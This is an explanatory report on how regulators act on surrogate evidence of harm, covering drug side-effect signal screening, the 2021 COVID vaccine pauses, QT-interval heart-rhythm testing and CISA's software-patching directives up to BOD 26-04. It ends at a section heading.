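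A low ratio doesn't guarantee safety either. If another drug, known to cause liver damage, added 2,400 reports of liver failure to the comparison group, the first drug's PRR would fall from 10 to about 2, even though the drug itself hadn't changed. To avoid missing side effects in this way, the agency's reviewers also look at certain serious events that medicines are known to cause, even when the statistics raise no alert.

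### How well screening performs

Candore and colleagues tested the agency's statistical screen against the side effects already listed on the labels of medicines authorised for the whole EU. The screen had flagged 11.2 percent of them, a measure called sensitivity. But 81 percent of the listed side effects had never appeared in a report to the database, so no statistic could have found them. Among those that had been reported, the screen flagged well over half. *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016), an earlier agency evaluation, gave a sensitivity of 35.6 percent. Such figures depend heavily on the list of known side effects that the evaluators use.

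In the later study, 13.6 percent of alerts matched a listed side effect. Screening is meant to find side effects that come to light after a drug goes on sale. When Candore and colleagues counted only those, screening detected 25.7 percent of them, and only 4.2 percent of alerts matched one. The comparison treats any alert missing from the list as false, so it may count some undiscovered side effects as errors. Two experienced assessors checked 40 of these "false" alerts and found none worth pursuing.

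A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real side effects. In the study, requiring five cases instead of three removed about 15,400 false alerts and 434 real ones, or about 35 false alerts for each real one. That is sensible if reviewers would otherwise have no time to investigate properly, but it would be a poor choice if each missed alert concerned a deadly reaction and checking took a few minutes.

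The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) describes a test of a version of the PRR screening rule on past data for 405 important side effects that regulators had added to labels. The rule would have flagged 54 percent of them earlier than the regulators' usual methods did, by an average of almost two and a half years. It would have flagged 20 percent later and missed 27 percent during the study period. Reviewers would have had to investigate about seven alerts for each side effect they caught early.

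Alerts that pass human review are much more likely to lead to action. The European Medicines Agency reports that in 2025 its staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, closed 74 percent without validating them and sent only 33 (2.7 percent) to the safety committee. National authorities contributed 27 more. Of these 60 signals, 26 (43 percent) led to a change in the product's label, 12 needed only routine monitoring and one led to a formal review. The other 21 were still under assessment at the end of the year, so the label changed in two-thirds of the cases the committee had resolved. Over the past ten years, the yearly share of signals that led to a label change has ranged from 25 to 49 percent.

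Cutroneo and colleagues note that regulators list some side effects as a precaution, without real evidence that the drug causes them. A label change therefore does not prove that the drug was at fault, and nobody knows what share of label changes are false alarms. An unnecessary warning does little harm compared with withdrawing a useful drug, but long lists of doubtful warnings can make the important ones harder to notice.

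### The vaccine pauses of 2021

In March 2021 European doctors began to report blood clots in unusual places, especially the veins that drain the brain, in people who had recently received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. The patients also had low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. In April American doctors reported the same combination after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Regulators don't know how many people have taken most drugs, but governments had counted the vaccine doses, so regulators could compare the number of cases with the number expected among that many unvaccinated people.

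| Date | Authority | Evidence at the time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Denmark | One Danish death; 30 clotting events of all kinds among about 5 million vaccinated people in Europe | Paused AstraZeneca |
| 15 March | Germany | 7 clots in the brain's veins after 1.6 million doses | Paused AstraZeneca |
| 18 March | United Kingdom | 5 such clots with low platelets after 11 million doses | Continued |
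| 18 March | European Medicines Agency | 25 cases of rare clotting disorders among about 20 million vaccinated people | Advised continuing, with a warning |
| 7 April | United Kingdom | 79 cases, 19 of them fatal, after 20 million doses | Continued, but advised offering under-30s another vaccine |
| 13 April | United States | 6 cases after 6.8 million doses | Paused Johnson & Johnson |
| 14 April | Denmark | An estimated one case per 40,000 vaccinated people | Dropped AstraZeneca |
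| 23 April | United States | 15 cases after about 8 million doses | Resumed Johnson & Johnson, with a warning |

Norway and Iceland paused AstraZeneca's vaccine on the same day as Denmark. France, Italy and Spain paused it on the same day as Germany. Belgium and Poland kept using it.

Denmark's first pause rested on weak statistical evidence. Blood clots are common, and the European Medicines Agency said they were no more common in vaccinated people than in the general population. Germany had stronger evidence. The Paul Ehrlich Institute, Germany's vaccine regulator, calculated that about one clot in the brain's veins would be expected in the two weeks after vaccination, but doctors had reported seven. If the true average were one, seven or more would occur by chance about once in 12,000 times. That is less decisive than it sounds, because if 30 countries each watched 100 illnesses, a coincidence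 that rare would turn up somewhere about one time in five.

Pooling the data largely removed this doubt. Among people under 50, the European Medicines Agency counted 12 such clots when 1.35 were expected, an excess that would occur by chance less than once in ten million times. In early April, research groups in Germany and Norway published a likely mechanism. Their patients had antibodies that activated platelets, as happens in a rare reaction to the blood thinner heparin. On 7 April, less than four weeks after Denmark's pause, the agency concluded that the illness should be listed as a very rare side effect. Its standard timetable would have allowed four months for the assessment alone.

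The British figures show how misleading an early rate can be. The reported rate rose from about one case per 2 million doses in mid-March to about one per 250,000 two weeks later. Patients took time to fall ill, and doctors who had heard of the illness knew what to look for. Denmark's estimate was six times the later British rate. Age probably explains part of the gap, because Britain had begun with older people, who seemed to be at lower risk, while several other countries had at first limited the vaccine to people under 65.

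Pausing AstraZeneca's vaccine also carried less risk in Denmark than in Britain. Denmark had few infections, had already vaccinated most of its oldest people and could use other vaccines, while Britain relied heavily on AstraZeneca's. Cambridge University's Winton Centre, which studies how to communicate risk, compared the vaccine's harms and benefits at Britain's low infection rates at the time. For every 100,000 people in their twenties, vaccination would prevent 0.8 admissions to intensive care over 16 weeks and cause 1.1 serious clots. For people in their sixties, it would prevent 14 admissions and cause 0.2 clots. Stopping vaccination for everyone would therefore have done far more harm than good, but giving young adults another vaccine made sense if one was available.

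American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine at a reported rate of about one case per million doses, lower than the British rate. But the vaccine made up less than 5 percent of the doses given in the United States, so pausing it disrupted few vaccinations. It also used the same kind of technology as AstraZeneca's, a modified virus that cannot multiply, and six cases of the same unusual illness were more convincing after the European cases. The pause gave regulators time to warn doctors against the usual treatment for clots, heparin, which might make this illness worse. By the time they lifted the pause after ten days, they had learned that the risk was concentrated in women under 50.

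Politics also played a part. The head of Italy's medicines agency said his country's pause was a political choice that followed the decisions in Germany and France. Pauses could also damage confidence in the vaccine. A YouGov poll published on 22 March, days after Germany and France had resumed vaccination, found that most people in both countries thought AstraZeneca's vaccine was unsafe. The poll could not separate the effect of the pauses from that of the reports of clots.

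The danger was real, but that alone did not justify every pause. The evidence in mid-March justified warning doctors everywhere, but it justified stopping vaccination only where people could soon get another vaccine or were unlikely to be infected while they waited. By mid-April Germany, France and Britain had all limited the vaccine by age, a more precise measure that the first few cases could not have supported.

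### The need for early victims

All these methods work only after some people have been harmed. The European Medicines Agency's statistical rule normally requires at least five reported cases, and if doctors report only one case in ten, about 50 people will have fallen ill by then. A single case may not be enough of a warning. Johnson & Johnson paused its main trial in October 2020 after a vaccinated man developed a clot in the brain, but resumed it when an investigation found no evidence that the vaccine was responsible. One case among the roughly 22,000 people vaccinated in the trial was not enough to establish whether the vaccine had caused it.

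Waiting for cases is tolerable for most medicines because the first victims are few compared with the people a warning can still protect. It works less well when a drug slightly raises the risk of a common illness, because doctors have little reason to suspect the drug. It fails if the first incident could be a catastrophe. To act before anyone is hurt, drug regulators need a surrogate measure, such as the change in the heart's electrical rhythm that they look for in tests of new drugs.

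## Heart-rhythm tests: regulating on a measurement that stands in for the harm

At the end of each heartbeat, the heart's main pumping chambers recharge electrically for the next one. The QT interval is the time on an electrocardiogram from the start of the chambers' electrical discharge to the end of the recharging, usually around 400 milliseconds. Some drugs slow the recharging and lengthen the interval, which makes the heart prone to torsades de pointes, a fast, abnormal rhythm that can cause sudden death. Torsades is rare even among people who take the drugs that cause it, but researchers can measure a change in the QT interval with a small group of volunteers. Since 2005, regulators have therefore asked the makers of most new drugs to measure this change before any case of torsades has occurred.

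### Terfenadine and cisapride

In 1989 doctors at a naval hospital in Maryland recognised the first case of torsades linked to terfenadine, a common allergy drug, according to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*. The body normally converts terfenadine into fexofenadine, which relieves the allergy. If liver disease or a second medicine blocked the conversion, terfenadine built up in the blood and interfered with the potassium channels that recharge heart cells. Pater (2005), in *Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment*, reports that cardiologists examined ECGs during the drug's development, allegedly measuring them by eye and with callipers, but missed the effect.

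The FDA did not propose to withdraw terfenadine until January 1997. In its Federal Register notice (1997), the agency relied on the fact that patients could now take fexofenadine itself, which it had approved six months earlier. Fexofenadine offered essentially the same benefit without lengthening the QT interval, so the loss from a ban, C in the decision rule, had fallen almost to zero.

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, had no such replacement. By the end of 1999 the FDA had received 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms in people taking it, including 80 deaths (FDA, 2000). The manufacturer, Janssen Pharmaceutica, had revised the warnings several times, yet about 85 percent of the cases involved patients with known risk factors, according to its letter to doctors (Janssen Pharmaceutica, 2000). The company ended ordinary American sales in July 2000 but kept supplying some severely ill patients.

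Earlier studies of cisapride had been reassuring. *Systematic review*, a survey of cisapride and similar drugs, describes data on more than 23,000 patients that made cisapride look remarkably safe. A study of almost 37,000 patients found no clear excess of serious rhythm disorders, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 9.8, so the drug might have cut the risk to a fifth or raised it almost tenfold.

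A typical trial is too small to reliably detect a rare arrhythmia. If a drug causes torsades de pointes in one user in 100,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 3 percent chance of including a single case, while about 100 cases would occur among ten million users. This arrhythmia led to roughly a third of all drug withdrawals between 1990 and 2006, according to *Prediction of hERG inhibition of drug discovery compounds using biomimetic HPLC measurements*.

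### The 10-millisecond rule

In May 2005 regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on a common guideline, E14, through the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The guideline, *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), states that a lack of torsades in a drug's trials is not enough to dismiss the risk if ECGs suggest it. Under E14, companies should run a "thorough QT study", usually in healthy volunteers and early in a drug's development. Researchers compare the drug with a placebo. If possible, they test doses well above the normal one, because some patients will end up with unusually high levels of the drug in their blood, as happened with terfenadine.

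The QT interval shortens when the heart beats faster, so researchers first correct it for heart rate. One common formula, Fridericia's, divides the QT interval by the cube root of the time between beats in seconds. At 75 beats a minute, that time is 0.8 seconds, so a measured interval of 380 milliseconds becomes 409. Bazett's formula uses the square root and gives 425. This 16-millisecond difference is larger than the effects researchers are looking for, so a poor correction can create a false effect or hide a real one if the drug changes the heart rate. Researchers then calculate how much the corrected interval has changed since before the dose and subtract the change on placebo. If it grows by 6 milliseconds on the drug and 2 on placebo, the effect is 4 milliseconds.

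Regulators become concerned at a mean effect of about 5 milliseconds, because drugs with smaller effects do not appear to cause torsades. ICH concedes that these drugs may carry a risk too small to detect. Since no study measures the mean exactly, the formal test uses the upper end of the plausible range. A study is negative only if the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound on the drug's largest mean effect, at any time after the dose, is below 10 milliseconds. The bound is approximately:

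upper bound = mean effect + 1.645 × standard error

The standard error measures how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance. With a mean effect of 5 milliseconds, the study passes only if the standard error is below about 3 milliseconds.

Volanesorsen, a drug that lowers blood fats, had a negative result. Its largest mean effect was 3.0 milliseconds, according to *Treatment with Volanesorsen, a 2′-O-Methoxyethyl-Modified Antisense Oligonucleotide Targeting APOC3 mRNA*. The published interval implies a standard error of about 1.34 milliseconds, which puts the upper bound at 3.0 + 1.645 × 1.34, or 5.2 milliseconds.

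Oliceridine, an opioid painkiller, produced a positive result. *FDA's insights*, a review by FDA staff (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025), reports a mean effect of 12 milliseconds at a dose of 6 milligrams. With a standard error of about 1.2, the upper bound was 14. At 3 milligrams, the mean was 7 and the upper bound was 9, which is under the limit even though the mean is above 5.

An imprecise study can fail with a smaller effect. If the mean were 4 milliseconds and the standard error also 4, the upper bound would be 10.6 and the result positive. The burden of proof is therefore on the company, which has a reason to run a careful study. The company can meet this burden, unlike the one OSHA tried to place on industry over benzene, because it only has to show that an effect is smaller than a stated size, which a good study can do.

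After a negative result, later trials need only the usual ECG checks. After a positive result, the company must collect more ECGs in later trials, over the full range of doses and in patients at higher risk, such as those with heart failure or low potassium. A positive result does not mean that the drug causes arrhythmias. ICH calls the evidence on drugs with effects between 5 and 20 milliseconds inconclusive, but considers drugs with larger effects substantially more likely to cause arrhythmias.

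Regulators can refuse a drug that substantially lengthens the QT interval even if nobody taking it has had an arrhythmia, especially when existing treatments work well for most patients. They can also refuse or delay a drug that its maker has not adequately tested for this effect. A warning on the label may not be enough to win approval if doctors are unlikely to follow it, and many did not follow the warnings on cisapride. The FDA nevertheless approved oliceridine, with a limit on the daily dose.

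### The positive control

A confidence bound accounts for chance variation but not for a badly run study. If the people reading the ECGs miss small changes, or the recordings don't cover the hours when the drug is acting, the measured effect may be close to zero with a reassuringly narrow interval. Terfenadine passed its early ECG checks because of errors like these.

E14 therefore recommends a positive control, a reference drug known to lengthen the QT interval slightly, ideally by about 5 milliseconds. If the researchers detect its effect, the study has "assay sensitivity", meaning it could have detected a similar effect from the new drug. If they don't, a negative result for the new drug does not count. A company that omits the control must justify the omission and establish the study's sensitivity in another way.

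The usual reference drug is the antibiotic moxifloxacin. *Cardiac safety of indacaterol in healthy subjects*, for example, compares it with indacaterol, an inhaled lung drug. Ten minutes after volunteers took moxifloxacin, its measured effect was 1.8 milliseconds, which could easily have been chance. After an hour it was 10.8 milliseconds, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7.6 to 13.9. Indacaterol's effect never exceeded 3.3 milliseconds at any dose, and the upper bounds of its confidence intervals were all below 10. Because moxifloxacin's effect was detected in the same study, poor measurement is unlikely to explain why indacaterol's was small.

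The value of a negative result depends on how often the study would miss a real effect. Of the 424 QT study reports that the FDA reviewed between 2016 and mid-2024, 70 concerned drugs that lengthened the interval, or about 17 percent, according to Ji and colleagues. Suppose a new drug has that chance of lengthening it, and that drugs with no effect always pass. A negative result from a study that misses 90 percent of real effects lowers the chance only to about 15 percent. If the study misses 5 percent, the chance falls to about 1 percent. A positive control helps to show which kind of study it was. (Testers of AI models have a similar problem with elicitation, since a model may fail a dangerous task only because they did not bring out its full ability.)

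The control tests the measurement but cannot show that the volunteers took enough of the new drug, which is why the high doses matter. *No Evidence of QTc Interval Prolongation With Baxdrostat Treatment* reports tests of baxdrostat, a blood-pressure drug, at up to 32 milligrams, sixteen times the highest dose under study for patients. The control also cannot show that the QT interval is a good guide to torsades.

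### False alarms and abandoned drugs

Before testing a drug on people, companies usually check in the laboratory whether it blocks hERG, the potassium channel most often involved when a drug disturbs heart rhythm. This check uses one surrogate to predict another. Blocking hERG suggests the drug will lengthen the QT interval, and a longer interval suggests it may cause torsades, but either prediction can be wrong.

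Derakhchan, Rockley and colleagues (2026), in *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology*, write that hERG screening effectively eliminated the risk of approving drugs that could cause torsades. The screening was sensitive but not specific, so it also flagged drugs that posed no such risk. Verapamil, an old heart drug, for example, blocks hERG but also calcium channels, which offsets the effect. Sips, Bisotti and colleagues (2026), in *A Conceptual Translational Bench-to-Bedside Cardiac Safety Framework*, note that verapamil does not lengthen the QT interval to a clinically relevant degree.

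The link between the QT interval and torsades is also loose. *Prediction of hERG inhibition* reports that 15 percent of marketed drugs can lengthen the interval and 4 percent are associated with a risk of torsades. If the smaller group falls within the larger one, nearly three-quarters of the drugs that can lengthen the interval have no known link to torsades. Moxifloxacin lengthens the interval by about 10 milliseconds, yet researchers routinely give the drug to healthy volunteers.

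Critics fear that companies have dropped useful drugs as a result. In 2020 the European industry federation EFPIA warned that false positives in early testing would reduce the number of molecules entering development. Ji and colleagues acknowledge similar concerns among scientists. But neither counts the drugs lost. Companies tend to drop a suspect molecule before they consult a regulator, and nobody then learns whether it would have been safe or useful.

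According to *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations*, the guideline's main purpose was to show which drugs needed closer ECG monitoring in large trials. Regulators can fairly reply, then, that it was never meant to decide whether a drug causes torsades. Even so, a company choosing between two similar molecules has good reason to drop the one that will need extra trials and perhaps a warning label, even if a regulator would have approved it.

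Defenders can also point out that, according to Ji and colleagues, no drug has left the American market because of torsades since the FDA began to apply the guideline. *Computational cardiology and risk stratification for sudden cardiac death* lists the painkiller propoxyphene, withdrawn in 2010, among drugs removed over effects on the heart's recharging and rhythm, but propoxyphene had been on sale for decades, so its withdrawal was not a failure to screen a new drug. The record is good evidence that testing catches dangerous new drugs, but a screen that also rejected far too many safe ones would produce the same record.

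### Smaller studies and better predictions

Regulators have since made the test cheaper by accepting a different analysis. The original analysis compared the drug with placebo at each time point. Concentration-response modelling instead fits a line through all the measurements, relating the change in the QT interval to the concentration of the drug in the blood. If the interval lengthens by 1 millisecond for every 100 nanograms per millilitre, the expected effect at 400 nanograms per millilitre is about 4 milliseconds. The upper bound on the effect at the highest concentration likely in patients must still be below 10 milliseconds.

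In a 2015 trial, the method correctly classified six drugs, five of which lengthened the QT interval (*Leveraging model-informed approaches for drug discovery and development in the cardiovascular space*). ICH accepted the method that December. Ji and colleagues found that thorough QT studies using it as the main analysis needed 35 to 67 percent fewer participants, depending on the design. Companies can also apply it to the first safety trials in people and avoid a separate QT study.

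These early trials do not need a positive control if they reach twice the highest concentration expected in patients. If the effect is proportional to concentration, a drug that adds 10 milliseconds at the expected maximum adds 20 at double that level, which is much easier to detect. Among companies that asked to rely on an early trial but later ran a thorough QT study, the FDA had turned down 36 of 38 requests, most often because the concentrations were too low.

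The line can also be misleading. Macimorelin lengthened the QT interval well after the drug's concentration had peaked, and nobody could explain its effect on the heart. A model based on the single high dose in the thorough study suggested a smaller effect at lower doses. But an earlier trial had tested two lower doses, and the interval followed the same course at both as it did at the high dose.

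Many cancer drugs are too toxic to test on healthy volunteers, and doctors often cannot ethically give patients a placebo. Regulators therefore accept weaker studies of these drugs, but when such a study puts the upper bound below 10 milliseconds, they conclude only that a true effect as large as 20 milliseconds is unlikely.

Since 2013, a research programme called the Comprehensive in Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA) has tried to predict arrhythmias more directly. Scientists measure a drug's effects on several of the heart's electrical channels and use a computer model to calculate the combined effect on a heart cell. They then check the prediction on human heart cells grown from stem cells, and later against ECGs from early trials. This approach can identify a drug like verapamil, whose effects on the channels cancel out. In a demonstration by Sips and colleagues, a simplified model wrongly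 rated verapamil as high-risk, while a fuller one correctly predicted that it would not lengthen the QT interval. Several of the researchers work for a company that hosts such models, and the team chose drugs whose effects were already known.

ICH's revised guidance, *Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (February 2022), made the CiPA methods optional follow-up tests. It also gave more weight to a "double negative", in which a drug shows little risk of blocking hERG and does not lengthen the QT interval in animals. A double negative can make up for a human trial that does not reach twice the expected concentration.

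The FDA accepted such a combination as equivalent to a thorough QT study for nirmatrelvir, part of the Covid-19 treatment Paxlovid. The QT study it accepted had only ten volunteers, and the drug's level in their blood reached 1.5 times the expected maximum. But the laboratory tests indicated a wide safety margin, and the QT interval did not lengthen in monkeys at twice the expected maximum.

Thorough QT studies fell from 75 percent of the reports the FDA reviewed in 2016 to 41 percent in 2023. Their number stayed fairly stable because companies submitted more reports overall. European regulators have also become more flexible. Sips and colleagues cite a review of 110 requests to the European Medicines Agency for advice on QT testing. In 81 percent of them, applicants sought to avoid a dedicated study. The agency agreed to 70 percent of those requests and conditionally to another 9 percent.

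CiPA has had less influence on decisions. Derakhchan and colleagues describe an FDA comparison in which the stem-cell tests detected 80 percent of the drugs that lengthened the QT interval in people and correctly identified 83 percent of those that did not. The sample was small, and detecting a longer interval is different from predicting torsades. As of April 2026, Derakhchan and colleagues knew of no published case in which CiPA data had decided whether a regulator approved a drug.

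## Orders to repair software: from severity scores to evidence of attack

The FDA reviews about 50 QT studies a year, while security agencies face tens of thousands of newly published software vulnerabilities, of which attackers will use only a small fraction. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to repair vulnerabilities by a deadline. In 2019 it based deadlines on how much damage an attack could do. In 2021 it added a rule based on evidence that attackers were already using a vulnerability, and in June 2026 it replaced both rules with one that combines the two criteria.

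### Severity scores

The 2019 directive covered systems that anyone could reach from the internet. It gave agencies 15 days to repair a "critical" flaw and 30 days to repair a "high" one. The labels came from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical.

The basic CVSS score is a surrogate measure that combines the ease of an attack with its impact. In version 3.1, the usual calculation is:

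ease = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − c)(1 − i)(1 − a))

The four factors in the first line depend on whether an attacker can strike over a network, how complicated the attack is, whether it requires an account, and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. In the second line, c, i and a stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If an attacker can easily take over a machine from anywhere without an account or a user's help, the ease is 3.89 and the impact 5.87. They add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If a user first has to click on a link, the ease falls to 2.84 and the score to 8.8, which under the 2019 rule gave an agency twice as long to make the repair.

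The basic score leaves out whether anyone is using the flaw. CISA's 2021 directive, *BOD 22-01*, notes that many critical flaws are so complex that researchers have demonstrated them only in laboratories. Attackers also combine lower-scored flaws, using one to get in and others to gain more control. CISA estimated that attackers had publicly exploited less than 4 percent of all known vulnerabilities.

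### The catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

The 2021 directive created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA adds a flaw if it has an official identification number, reliable evidence of active exploitation (use by attackers against real systems), and a clear remedy, such as an update from the manufacturer. Agencies then had two weeks to repair it, or six months if its number dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten these periods when the risk was grave. It granted no waivers, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

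CISA defines active exploitation as running, or trying to run, malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, security research and proofs of concept don't count. Failed attacks do, even against a honeypot (a decoy that defenders set up to attract attackers), so a vulnerability can meet the definition before anyone has been harmed.

CISA questions the companies and researchers who report attacks, and traces news stories back to their original sources. If it does not consider a report fully accurate, it leaves the flaw out of its catalog and keeps an internal note in case better evidence appears. It removes a flaw from the catalog only if the manufacturer's update causes more trouble than the flaw, and restores it once the manufacturer has fixed the update.

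At the end of 2025 the catalogue held about 1,500 of more than 300,000 published vulnerabilities, or roughly 0.5 percent. The share is low partly because a flaw is listed only if there is reliable evidence of attack and a remedy exists, and attackers may use flaws that don't meet both conditions.

### Orders before any known attack

CISA can also issue emergency directives, which have a lower legal threshold. They require a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or incident that poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security.

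CISA used this power in *ED 20-02*, issued in January 2020 when Microsoft released repairs for several Windows flaws. One flaw let an attacker disguise malicious software as the work of a trusted company. According to Wccftech's *First 2020 Patch Tuesday Updates Are Out for Windows 10*, the US National Security Agency had reported this flaw to Microsoft, which rated it "important" but not "critical". CISA knew of no attacks, but it reasoned that attackers could study the repair to work out the flaw, that federal agencies used Windows widely, and that an attack could do serious damage. It gave agencies ten business days to install the repairs and advised them to disconnect any machine that missed the deadline.

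Researchers published working exploits for the disguise flaw within two days. No large wave of attacks became known, but CISA included the flaw in the first version of its catalogue in November 2021, which means it had found evidence of exploitation by then. No one can tell how many attacks the order prevented.

The evidence was stronger for Zerologon, a flaw that allowed anyone inside a Windows network to take control of the servers that manage its accounts. Microsoft released a repair on 11 August 2020. According to *US govt orders federal agencies to patch dangerous Zerologon bug by Monday*, many administrators did not realise how serious the flaw was until the security company Secura published a technical report in mid-September. Others released working exploits within hours of the report.

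CISA's *Emergency Directive 20-04* (2020) followed on 18 September and set a four-day deadline, according to The Register's *US cybersecurity agency issues super-rare emergency directive to patch Windows Server flaw* (2020). The flaw, Zerologon, had the maximum severity score of 10, but the servers it affected usually sit inside a network, so the 2019 rule for internet-facing systems seldom applied. CISA (2020) said it was assuming that attacks were already under way, because exploit code was public and attackers were known to use such code. Microsoft reported real attacks within a week. In October CISA and the FBI warned that hackers were combining Zerologon with other flaws to attack government networks. The hackers had entered some election support systems, though the agencies had no evidence that election data had been compromised.

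In both cases CISA treated the existence of a repair or an exploit as a reason to expect attacks. Attacks using Zerologon soon followed. But CISA had picked both flaws as unusually dangerous, so they are weak evidence of how often an attack would follow if it issued such orders routinely.

### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams that also maintains CVSS, publishes new estimates every day. A statistical model compares each flaw with earlier ones, using information such as its type, its age, who makes the software and whether exploit code is public. Honeypots and other sensors record which flaws attackers tried to use.

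FIRST compared the two scores on about 139,000 vulnerabilities in October 2023. Its sensors recorded attempts to exploit 3,852 of them over the next 30 days.

| Repair every flaw with | Flaws to repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CVSS of 7 or more | about 80,000 | 4% | 82% |
| EPSS of 10 percent or more | about 3,700 | 65% | 63% |

Precision, which FIRST calls "efficiency", is the share of selected flaws that attackers then tried to use, and coverage is the share of all the flaws attackers tried to use that the rule had selected. The EPSS rule required less than a twentieth as many repairs as the CVSS rule, but it missed about 1,400 flaws that attackers tried to use, compared with about 700 for the CVSS rule.

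These results depend on what the sensors can detect. A spy who uses a flaw against a few carefully chosen targets may never touch a honeypot, and the model then learns to treat such flaws as harmless. EPSS also estimates the chance of an exploitation attempt against any target, regardless of whether a particular agency's system is exposed or important.

A decision tree can include such local facts. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) and worked with CISA on a version for government. The user first records whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, only a proof of concept is public, or neither. The user then assesses whether an attacker could automate the attack, whether it would give partial or total control, and how much essential work or public welfare depends on the system. The answers lead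 to one of four recommendations, from repairing on the normal schedule to acting as soon as possible.

If a flaw is easy to exploit automatically, gives attackers total control and affects a vital system, CISA's decision tree recommends immediate action when attackers are already using it. If no exploitation is known, the tree recommends repairing the flaw sooner than usual. It also gives some weight to a public proof of concept, which is not grounds for adding a flaw to the catalogue.

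### The directive of June 2026

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) turns a similar set of questions into deadlines. An agency determines whether the vulnerable system is publicly exposed. CISA supplies the other three answers for each numbered vulnerability: whether it is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of exploiting it, and whether success gives partial or total control. DePinto and Wang, in *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, set out all 16 combinations, which fit into a smaller table:

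| Type of flaw | Exposed, in catalogue | Exposed, not in catalogue | Not exposed, in catalogue | Not exposed, not in catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable, total control | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check | 60 days |
| Automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not automatable, total control | 3 days + check | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| Not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days | 14 days | Next upgrade |

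"Check" means a forensic examination for signs that an attacker has already broken in, since a repair does not remove an intruder. According to Inside Privacy's summary, CISA's guidance recommends preserving evidence before installing the repair and completing a report within 72 hours. "Next upgrade" means the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

Any three of the four risk factors are enough for the three-day deadline, so evidence of exploitation is no longer essential. It still shortens the deadline more than exposure does. A flaw in the catalogue has a deadline of at most 14 days, even if it has no other risk factor, while a flaw whose only risk factor is exposure has a 60-day deadline. Agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities.

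Attackers' use of AI was one reason for the three-day limit. The directive says AI "may further narrow" the time between the release of a repair and its exploitation. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) quotes CISA's Chris Butera calling the order "an initial step" against the abilities of new models, and describes experts' worries about models like Anthropic's Mythos. Butera argued that agencies could not take weeks to repair systems that attackers could exploit automatically and in large numbers. CISA was therefore acting partly on a forecast about attackers. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that CISA chose three days instead of 24 hours because it believed agencies could meet that limit.

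FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, went further by requiring providers to assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't.

At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1 percent of vulnerabilities needed repair within three days, and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade (CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*). Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, nevertheless expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Denis Calderone, an executive at a security company, questioned who would make sure agencies carried out real risk assessments after deep cuts to CISA's staff and budget (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). The deadlines become binding on 7 December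 2026, so there is no record of compliance yet.

### The PHP flaws under all three rules

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, became public in October 2026 and show how much the choice of rule matters. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) gives their severity score as 9.2 and reports that an attacker could run code on a server without logging in. Details leaked before the planned announcement, and PHP's developers released repairs on 21 October. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

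CISA added both flaws to the catalogue on 26 October. Suppose that it rated them automatable and capable of giving total control, and that an agency detected them on the day of the repair. The deadlines would then have been:

| Rule | Internet-facing server | Internal server |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, severity | 5 November | None |
| 2021, known exploitation | 9 November | 9 November |
| 2026, combined | 24 October | 29 October |

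For the internet-facing server, the standard deadline under the 2021 rule would have been four days later than under the 2019 rule, because the two weeks began only when CISA listed the flaws. But the 2021 rule supplemented the older one, so the earlier date would have applied. The deadline under the 2026 rule would have fallen two days before the listing. The internal server would first have had until 20 December, and the listing would have brought the deadline forward to 29 October. CISA did order civilian agencies to repair the flaws by 29 October (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*).

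At the time, companies had recorded thousands of failed attacks. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks had both reported successful attacks, then retracted the claims. Dozens of governments and businesses had already taken websites offline. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, describes what appeared to be the first confirmed success, against a honeypot run by the AI company Perplexity. CISA could list the flaws without waiting for that confirmation because failed attempts are enough for a listing.

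### Does waiting for an attack guarantee a victim?

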